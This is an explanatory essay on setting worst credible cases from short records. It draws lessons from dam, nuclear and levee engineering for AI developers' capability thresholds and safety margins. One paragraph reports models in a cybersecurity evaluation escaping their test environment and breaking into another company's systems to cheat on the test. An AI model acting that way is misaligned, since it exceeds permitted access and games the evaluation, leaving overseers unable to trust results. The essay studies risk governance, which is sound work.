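# Setting worst credible cases for AI systems when the historical record is short

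## What a worst credible case is, and why a short record makes it hard to set

A worst credible case is the most severe event that decision-makers agree to treat as possible enough to plan for. Engineers who build dams and nuclear plants have to choose one and build for it, because nobody can afford to protect against every conceivable flood or earthquake. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), and the failure of any of them would probably kill people.

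The choice usually rests on a short record. A river gauge's records may go back a century, while the flood that would destroy the dam may come once in several thousand years. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities now have a similar problem, with only a few years of data.

### Choosing the event to build for

Engineers call the chosen event the *design-basis event*. It is the specific flood, earthquake or accident that a structure or system must be designed to withstand. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012) gives the example of a building code, which might require a building to survive a 7.0 earthquake. In *Design-basis phenomena*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a nuclear plant must withstand such an event without losing any system, structure or component that public health and safety depend on.

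Picking the event also determines what stays unprotected. If a spillway can pass 5,000 cubic metres of water a second, the dam's owners have in effect accepted whatever damage a flood of 6,000 would do. Such a flood is a *beyond-design-basis event*. MIT Technology Review's *What We Learned About Nuclear Safety from Fukushima* (2012) puts both the earthquake and the tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi in this class. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study such accidents to learn how much a design can withstand.

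In the US, Criterion 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires engineers choosing a worst case to start from the most severe natural event in the historical record for the site and its surroundings. They must then add "sufficient margin" for the limited accuracy and quantity of the data, and for the limited period over which the data were collected. The rule gives no figure for the margin, so someone has to judge how much worse the events missing from the record might be. The shorter the record, the more the answer depends on that judgement.

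### What an empty record can rule out

Hydrologists describe a flood by its *annual exceedance probability*, the chance that a flood of that size or larger occurs in a given year. Its *return period* is the inverse of that probability, so a flood with a 1 percent annual exceedance probability is called a "100-year flood". The name misleads people because it suggests a timetable, as the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. In 98 years of data from the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, since 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26.

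The same arithmetic shows that a quiet record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a town has kept good records for 400 years, and a flood large enough to destroy its dam has a return period of 1,000 years. The chance that any one year passes without such a flood is 1 − 1/1000. If the years are independent, the chance that all 400 do is (1 − 1/1000)^400 ≈ 0.67, so about two in three towns in this position would have no such flood on record. The records would need to cover about 3,000 years to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

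An engineer does not know the return period in advance, but can calculate how high the annual probability *p* of an event could be after *n* years without one. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would make *n* years without an event less than 5 percent likely. The upper limit is then the value that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 400 years without an event, the annual probability could still be as high as about 3/400, or one event every 133 years on average, at 95 percent confidence.

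| Years of record with no event | Chance of such a record if the true return period is 1,000 years | Highest annual probability still compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 63% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 400 | 67% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

(The top row uses the exact formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut breaks down when *n* is very small.)

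The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often an event that nobody has seen could occur, not an estimate of how often it does. Four hundred years without the flood are no evidence that it comes every 133 years. The calculation also assumes that the annual probability stays the same, which is doubtful even for rivers. USGS lists changes in land use and climate cycles among the things that make flood estimates inaccurate. The rule also doesn't limit how large the event could be.

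Even with many recorded floods, the estimates are imprecise. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS estimates with 90 percent confidence that the 1 percent flood is between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second. The top of that range is about 50 percent higher than the bottom, a difference of more than two feet in water level.

Floods on the Big Piney involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory uncertainty* is variation treated as chance within a given model, which more study of that model does not remove. Whether the 1 percent flood arrives next year is uncertain in this sense, and would be even if hydrologists knew the flood's exact size. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model is right. It accounts for most of the width of the range for the 1 percent flood, and it includes any doubt about whether the hydrologists fitted the right statistical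 curve. Another century of measurements would reduce this uncertainty. A short record mainly increases epistemic uncertainty, and two engineers who agree about every measurement can still disagree about which flood to build for.

### How a threat becomes a test

The AI counterpart of the gauge reading is the *capability evaluation*, a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators might test whether a model can exploit a hidden flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of text. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines an ability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive test result alone does not make an ability dangerous. A *threat model* describes such a pathway from an AI system's abilities to a specific harm.

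Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* how to get from a threat model to a test, and follow one example all the way through.

1. Evaluators settle what decision the test will inform. In the example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and cares only about the coming year and about one jurisdiction.
2. They choose the threat model and narrow it to particular scenarios. Here the worry is that software developers with no security training, employed at critical infrastructure, could use the system to attack their own employer. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody writes a scenario about one.
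3. They look for the ability that would make the critical difference. These insiders can already program and already know the site, so help with either would add little. What they lack is a way to move from one machine to others across the network while still running malicious code.
4. They set a *capability threshold*, the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. One candidate is that the system can write code that moves through the network and that standard security software would probably miss.

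Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute after the results are in does far more damage. That is sensible, but it also fixes much of the worst case before anyone runs a test. By the second step, the official has already excluded outside attackers, foreign targets and everything more than a year away.

Companies now build their safety policies around such thresholds, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The threats they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

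A test can also underestimate a model's capabilities, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse the test. Evaluators therefore work on *capability elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. When Anthropic tested its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons, it ran many of the tests on an earlier version with the safeguards removed. Even that version occasionally refused, but Anthropic judged that the refusals did not significantly affect its conclusions.

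### Why the AI record is so short

Anthropic published the first of these company policies in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so the practice of testing models against declared danger thresholds is about three years old. AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own are not much older. The UK's AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete unaided has been doubling every few months, according to CSIS. Most of the record therefore describes systems much weaker than those now in use.

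The record also contains no catastrophe, though it does contain warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident was serious but far from the mass-casualty events that the threat models describe.

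For three years without a catastrophe, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the annual probability of one. This application to AI is the author's own. The 63 percent is not a believable estimate of the risk, because other evidence, including what the models of those years could and could not do, suggests the risk is lower. The calculation also assumes a constant annual probability, which is hard to defend for a technology that changes this quickly. It still shows that the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about how likely one is. Anyone arguing that the risk is small therefore needs other evidence, and evaluators mostly use measured capability.

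### What capping at observed capabilities means

Suppose evaluators could place abilities on a single scale. Let *c* be the highest level they have observed in a model, *m* the safety margin they add, and *k* the level a particular threat requires. To *cap a threat model at observed capabilities* is to treat that threat as live only if *k* ≤ *c* + *m*. The worst credible case is then the worst harm among the live threats. If *k* is higher than *c* + *m*, evaluators keep the threat on their list and continue to watch for it, but the full safeguards against it are not needed yet.

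A cap based on observed capability limits only which threats a developer treats as current and which safeguards it must have in place now. Companies can still name larger dangers, and they do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists AI systems that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and pairs that threshold with safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires companies to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached.

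Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains an almost pure case. One of its threat models is the creation of novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could "not yet" give meaningful help with this. The only current mitigation it listed for the threat was continued monitoring of capabilities, and it rated the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty".

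Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 later in the year was more mixed. Anthropic called the threat from automated research "not applicable" to the model because it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its research staff. It found that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities. For known weapons, Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the full protections as if it had. Anthropic doesn't give a number for *m*, but it plainly used one in the two weapons cases.

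The rule depends on the accuracy of its estimates, including *k*. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it automated the work completely. If METR is right, the threat begins at a lower level of ability than the argument assumed, and a model could reach that level even if every measurement of *c* was correct.

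Capping resembles Criterion 2, which also adds a margin to the highest point on the record. The comparison is the author's, and it fails in at least two ways. A flood record contains the events the engineer fears, but an evaluation record contains only abilities, so the developer needs a threat model to connect them to harm. A developer can also test again with every new model, while a dam stands for generations based on one choice.

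### Four ways to choose

Engineers have dealt with short records in four main ways, and each has a counterpart in AI. Some take the worst flood or the strongest AI ability on record, add a margin, and revise the result as the record grows. Others look for a physical limit, such as the most rain the atmosphere could deliver to a river basin or, for AI, the materials and laboratories needed to make a weapon. A third group uses hazard curves and logic trees to estimate how often events of every size occur, then decides how much risk to accept instead of setting a single maximum. A fourth group holds that any chosen worst case may turn out too small, so designers should not rely on any single one and should make sure that the dam, reactor or AI system still fails tolerably when something larger happens.

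## The case for staying close to what has been observed

The best argument for staying close to observations is probably that they help people settle disagreements about how bad a case to plan for. Members of a levee board can always imagine a worse storm, such as two hurricanes arriving together or one stalling over the city for a week. The board can't build for all of these, and without a record it has no good way to decide which are too far-fetched. When there is a record, even an incomplete one, an engineer who wants to plan for a bigger storm has to explain which measurements make it plausible, and colleagues can check them.

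Protection also costs money and means giving up some benefits. A taller levee needs a wider base, so the city has to buy and clear more land. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected the security required for its first weapons threshold to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate research questions. If no existing model could support the threat, a developer makes these sacrifices for little benefit.

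It is also hard to design safeguards for systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic wrote in the same policy that it could not anticipate which measures would suit models "far beyond the current frontier". Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued similarly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that because mitigations for capabilities far past today's are hard to anticipate, researchers do better to work on the capabilities they can foresee and extend that work as the frontier moves. Someone who tried in 2019 to design protections against today's AI agents would have had to guess what an agent would look like. This is a reason to wait before building safeguards against distant threats, but it isn't evidence that those threats are many years away. A developer who doesn't know how to make a system safe could also decide not to build it.

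The last argument is that developers can test again. A cap on today's threats only has to hold until the next evaluation, when the evaluators can raise it. The other three arguments depend on this one. Keeping protection modest is reckless unless there will be a chance to add more in time, such as the forty years New Orleans had.

### The storm behind the New Orleans levees

In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers needed a hypothetical hurricane to design flood defences against. Howard Graham and Dwight Nunn of the US Weather Bureau reviewed the storms that had struck the Atlantic and Gulf coasts since 1900. They described each storm by its central pressure, the distance from its centre to its strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction. For each stretch of coast, they then combined severe values of these measures into a hypothetical storm. They published the result in 1959 as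 the *standard project hurricane*, defined as the most severe combination "reasonably characteristic" of a region, excluding extremely rare combinations.

Corps planners moved this storm along whichever track would push the most water against each part of the city's defences. They calculated how high the surge and waves would be and set the height of the levees to match. They expected such a storm about once in 200 years, which gives a 22 percent chance of at least one storm as bad or worse in 50 years, since 1 − (1 − 1/200)^50 ≈ 0.22.

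The definition's weak point was that it excluded storms combining several extremes, such as very low pressure, great size and a damaging track, although each of these can occur in an ordinary bad storm. Graham and Nunn had fewer than sixty years of data, and a storm that comes once in 300 years has a more than 80 percent chance of being absent from a record that short. Its absence could not show whether it was nearly impossible or only uncommon.

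Later storms provided some of the missing evidence. Hurricane Betsy flooded much of New Orleans in September 1965. The Weather Bureau then raised the wind speeds of the standard storm, and Congress authorised the levee project the following month. In 1969 Hurricane Camille came ashore in Mississippi, little more than an hour's drive from the city, and was far more intense than the standard storm. The National Weather Service issued revised criteria in 1979, but the Corps kept building to the 1965 version of the storm. The project was supposed to take about 13 years, but it was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived in August 2005.

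The Corps set up the main engineering inquiry, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, which counted 50 major breaches and found two quite different kinds of failure.

- **Levees that the water overtopped.** On the eastern side of the city the surge and waves were higher than the designers had planned for. Water poured over the levees and eroded them from behind. Overtopping and erosion caused 46 of the 50 breaches. Some stretches also stood lower than intended, because the ground had sunk and the engineers had relied on outdated elevation benchmarks.
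- **Walls that failed below their design level.** Four floodwall sections, one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Industrial Canal, gave way before the water reached the top. As the walls leaned away from the canal, a gap opened on the water side. Water filled the gap and pushed against soil that was weaker than the designers had assumed.

Only the first kind of failure is evidence about the choice of worst case. The four walls would have failed in a storm smaller than the one the Corps had chosen, so choosing a bigger standard storm would not have saved them unless it had also led someone to check the soil.

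The overtopped levees count against this view, but perhaps less than people suppose. Starting from recorded storms produced a design that was too weak in the east, but it also gave the Corps two clear occasions to revise that design. The Corps did not take the second, after 1979. It is hard to say how much water the newer criteria would have kept out, because Katrina was unusually large and the levees were also too low and easily eroded. New Orleans shows most clearly that an observed worst case goes out of date and that an owner can know this for decades without acting. AI developers can retest far faster than a city can raise a levee (the comparison is the author's own), but putting in place the safeguards that a bad result calls for can take much longer than the test.

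### How Anthropic's thresholds work

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and the changes show what happened when a company tried to follow this view. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Ordinary models needed ASL-2. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed at least the security half of the ASL-3 protections.

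The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A fourfold rise in *effective compute* was enough. This measure expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement in the older model. Six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and capability elicitation was also enough.
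2. If the model met either condition, evaluators mapped the threats and tested for the skills that each one required. They had to use versions without the safety training, and to consider the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also made an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show that it was, the company had to act as though the model had crossed.
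4. A model that had crossed needed the stronger safeguards. If they weren't ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures of equal strength or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

The third step is the best feature of the design because it makes uncertainty a reason for protection, so an evaluator can't use an unclear result to justify carrying on as before. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out a risk from models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

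The size of the margin is a weaker part of the case. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the models that passed its tests and the dangerous level. A model that only just kept the buffer at one test and then grew fourfold would still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger at the next. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observations and rough predictions, and it thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

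In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the time-based interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. Both changes were reasonable on their own, but together they meant a longer wait between tests and a margin of unstated size. Under version 2.2, Anthropic still included some "headroom" for improvements that outsiders might make to a model in the months after testing, but conceded that these were very difficult to estimate.

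### From required safeguards to Risk Reports

Anthropic's early policy, as GovAI recounts, promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. A threshold therefore still determines when Anthropic must explain itself, but it commits the company less firmly to a particular response.

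Anthropic gives its explanation in a *Risk Report*, which describes, for each threat, the route to harm, the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether a threshold has been crossed. It must also argue that the benefits justify the overall risk. Under version 3.4, it publishes a report every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days after recognising the danger. If a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, outside reviewers must see a fuller version.

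The February rewrite, version 3.0, also dropped the entry-level-researcher threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". One replacement concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and another concerns a dramatic acceleration of research.

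A model meets the research threshold in version 3.4 if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

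Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the pace might well stay level. The reasoning is understandable, but the change also means that AI could make a large contribution without crossing the threshold if total progress looks normal.

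### Margins at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in the EU code

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two main levels of capability. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with *Critical* capability could create unprecedented routes to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards against High capability before release, and against Critical capability during development as well. Its evaluators start with automated tests, then specialists study the model more closely. OpenAI allows for error by being willing to act without proof, not by adding a numerical margin. In July 2025, for example, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

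Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Evaluators set an *alert threshold* below each level to leave time to prepare. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between rounds. This is a sensible way to justify a margin because it ties the margin's size to the time between tests. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations.

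Under the European Union's code of practice, companies that sign must define measurable *risk tiers*, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. They must also estimate when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached, and add a safety margin. The code doesn't specify the margin's size but lists what it must allow for, including improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around. A company that followed this list would at least have to explain its margin, though it could still choose a small one.

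All these margins start from a test result, so they are only as good as the capability elicitation behind it. Under the EU code, evaluators must match the effort of the people who might realistically misuse the model. Anthropic set itself much the same standard in version 2.2. But when it reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. Still, a determined attacker would have tried both techniques, and an evaluation is closer to a lower bound on what a model can do than to a measurement of it.

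### A margin taken from the record in doubt

The main objection is that developers add a margin because they don't fully trust the record, yet they use the same record to decide how large the margin should be. If past models improved smoothly, a modest margin looks ample, but it will be wrong if the next model does not improve as the earlier ones did, which is the case the margin exists for. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Graham and Nunn had a similar problem, because they had to judge which combinations were extremely rare from a record too short to contain many rare storms.

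Defenders of the view can reply that the margin only has to last until the next test, not cover every future model, and that the developer can use an early-warning threshold to know when to start preparing. This is a good reply, and it narrows the question from how bad things could ever get to how much could happen in a few months.

Suppose tests are *T* months apart and safeguards take *L* months to get ready after a warning. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a test, so safeguards are not ready until *T* + *L* months later. If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows in that time by a factor of 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*). The dangerous level therefore has to be at least that many times the alert level.

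*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent value for *d* of about 3.6 months. This is how long it takes for the time horizon of AI models to double. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The table compares this pace with one half as fast.

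| Months from one test until new safeguards are ready (*T* + *L*) | Growth if ability doubles every 7.2 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The calculation is the author's own, and time horizons on mostly software tasks are a poor guide to other abilities, such as skill with pathogens. But the lesson doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When progress doubles in speed, a developer must either halve the whole cycle, including the time it takes to build safeguards, or square the margin. If tests are six months apart and preparation takes another six months, a margin of 3.2 would have been enough at the slower pace, but the developer now needs a margin of 10.

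AI progress does seem to have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR made this estimate by studying Anthropic from the inside. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

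A precise threshold doesn't help much when the result falls very close to it. In August this year, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, which put it below its own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

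The timing is more worrying. Zinner compared successive drafts of the prospectus Anthropic filed for its planned share sale. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Then on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A pace measured over several generations of models can only be known late, so Anthropic could get an early warning only by using a forecast.

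That was probably the right decision, and the policy allowed it with the words "or expect". It also departs from the strict form of the view. A company that acts on expected capabilities can no longer settle disputes by pointing to a test result. Zinner notes that readers outside Anthropic have too little of the forecasting evidence to assess the decision.

A developer can also meet the condition by waiting. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had held back new models from general release because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay gives researchers six more weeks and could be extended if Amodei is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened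 its monitoring, and will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors. Holding back a release gives a developer time to improve the safeguards for that model, but it does much less to slow the next one, and competitors don't have to wait.

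## The case for a ceiling set by physical limits

Sometimes an engineer doesn't need a margin. If a reservoir holds 40 million cubic metres of water, a dam break can't send more than that down the valley, whether the gauge downstream has been running for ten years or two hundred. People who hold the second view look for limits of this kind. They accept that a short record may contain nothing close to the worst event. But if nature or a shortage of some resource imposes a maximum, engineers can find it, design for it and worry much less about the length of the record.

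For American dams, the most important physical limit is on rainfall. Engineers have long designed the dams whose failure would be most dangerous for the *probable maximum precipitation* (PMP), traditionally the greatest rainfall judged physically possible at a place. The US Weather Bureau first called it "maximum possible precipitation". Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025), in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)*, quote the original definition, a depth that "can be reached but not exceeded". "Possible" was changed to "probable" after new storms forced meteorologists to revise their figures.

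### Estimating the most it could rain

The method goes back to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and neighbouring states. Engineers protecting Ohio's Miami River collected the greatest storms from around the country and worked out what each would have done over their own valley. In the 1940s the Weather Bureau added a correction for moisture. The National Academies describe the procedure, which has four main steps:

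1. Meteorologists choose the largest recorded storms from a wide region. Many of the measurements come from containers that happened to be outside. A storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours in July 1942, and the instrument was a mason jar.
2. They scale each storm up to the most moisture the air could have held at that place and time of year.
3. They move the storm to the site they are studying and adjust it for the moisture available there and for any mountains.
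4. They plot the results for different durations and areas, and draw a smooth curve over the highest points. This curve is the *envelope*, and the PMP is read from it.

The second step uses a simple ratio. Let *P* be the rain that fell and *W* the *precipitable water*, which is the depth of water that would result if all the vapour in the column of air overhead condensed. Then

*P*(maximised) = *P*(observed) × *W*(maximum) / *W*(storm)

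Suppose a storm dropped 500 mm from air holding 50 mm of precipitable water, and the air there can hold at most 65 mm in that season. The maximised storm drops 500 × 65/50 = 650 mm. If the dam is somewhere slightly drier, with a maximum of 60 mm, moving the storm there reduces the figure to 650 × 60/65 = 600 mm. Meteorologists cap the first ratio at 1.5, a limit for which the Academies found no clear justification.

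Rain also depends on how strongly winds drive moist air together and upwards, and the Weather Bureau had almost no measurements of those winds inside great storms. It therefore used rainfall as a measure of the wind. This works only if at least one storm in the collection had winds "very near the maximum that nature can be expected to produce". The method still depends on the historical record, because if the collection has missed the most violent storms, adding moisture to milder ones may not make up the difference.

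The estimated ceiling also depends on meteorologists' judgment about where a storm could have happened, so it isn't purely a physical limit. In the federal estimates, the Smethport storm could have happened anywhere in a strip about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, but not across the Appalachians. Several eastern states have since commissioned their own studies, and the National Academies report that some of the new estimates are 20 to 60 percent below the federal ones, largely because the consultants considered a smaller range of locations for Smethport and a few other storms.

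### From rainfall to a flood, and from a fault to an earthquake

Engineers estimate the *probable maximum flood* by putting the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) into a computer model of the river basin. They also specify how the rain varies from hour to hour and place to place, how wet the ground already is, how much snow could melt, how full the reservoirs are and how operators will run the gates. The model then calculates the flood's peak flow, total volume and highest water level. If the flood would go over the top of the dam, the owner might raise the crest or keep the reservoir lower.

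These choices can greatly change the estimated flood. About half of the high-hazard dams in the United States have drainage areas smaller than 20 square kilometres. On a 20-square-kilometre basin, 600 mm of rain is 12 million cubic metres of water. If the ground absorbs 100 mm, 10 million cubic metres run off, but if it absorbs 200 mm, only 8 million do. Engineers can assume the worse value for each choice, but then they don't know how unlikely the combination is. They have one independent check, which is to compare their estimate with traces of ancient floods, such as cave and riverbank deposits and tree scars, that sometimes go back thousands of years.

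Earthquake engineers reason in much the same way. The *maximum credible earthquake* is the largest earthquake they judge possible on a fault or in a region, stated without a probability. An earthquake's size depends on the area of fault that breaks and how far the two sides slip, and the fault's length and depth limit that area. Geologists map the fault, decide how much of it could break at once, and convert that length or area into a magnitude with a formula fitted to past earthquakes. In a widely used formula that Donald Wells and Kevin Coppersmith published in 1994, the magnitude is 5.08 + 1.16 × log₁₀(*L*), where *L* is the length of the break at the surface in kilometres.

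A 100-kilometre break gives a magnitude of 7.4. If the break could continue along a neighbouring fault of the same length, the magnitude would be about 7.7, with more than three times the energy. Geologists can't always tell in advance where a break will stop. The 1992 Landers earthquake in California ran through five faults they had mapped separately. The formula also gives an average, so an earthquake on a fault of that length could be a few tenths of a magnitude larger.

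### More than 75 years with few failures

Despite its weaknesses, the PMP has a very good practical record. Engineers have used it for more than 75 years, and the National Academies call it a successful standard because failures from floods larger than the design flood are "exceedingly rare".

This is stronger evidence than the record of any one river, because it comes from thousands of dams. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 dams had each stood for 50 years without such a failure. Over those 500,000 dam-years, the rule of three would put the annual chance of failure below about 6 in a million per dam. However, some states require a dam to withstand only a fraction of the PMP, and the dam-years aren't independent, because one storm can hit many dams at once. Still, the method must be at least partly right to have produced designs this durable.

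The method may work only because its design floods are very large. The record would look nearly the same whether a flood had a one-in-a-million annual chance or was physically impossible. The National Academies put the annual chance of exceeding current PMP estimates at roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. If every high-hazard dam in the country faced the 1-in-10,000 chance, about two a year would fail catastrophically. The rarity of failures therefore suggests that most dams are safer than that, but it can't show that the chance is zero.

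Hurricane Harvey showed that rainfall can exceed the PMP without destroying the structures designed for it. *Hurricane Harvey Highlights*, a 2019 study of the storm that flooded Houston in 2017, found that its rain partly exceeded the federal 72-hour PMP estimate. Yet major infrastructure in the city mostly survived, according to *A Detailed Rainfall Analysis and Probabilistic Perspective of Hurricane Harvey’s Extraordinary Rainfall*. Rain above the PMP threatens a dam only if it falls on the basin that drains to it, and even then the dam may withstand more than it was designed for.

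### What the National Academies concluded in 2024

In 1994, an earlier Academies committee found flaws in the method but advised against immediate widespread change, partly because it saw no clearly better alternative. The 2024 committee went further and found no compelling case yet, from either physical arguments or statistics, that rainfall has an upper bound.

This doesn't mean that rainfall is unlimited. The atmosphere contains a finite amount of water, so there must be some depth that no storm could reach. But a limit is useful to a dam builder only if someone can locate it, and if it is low enough to build for. The committee gave several reasons to doubt that the PMP is such a limit:

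- Storms have exceeded it. In September 1983 a storm near Prescott, Arizona, dropped 1.14 times one of the official PMP values for its area and duration.
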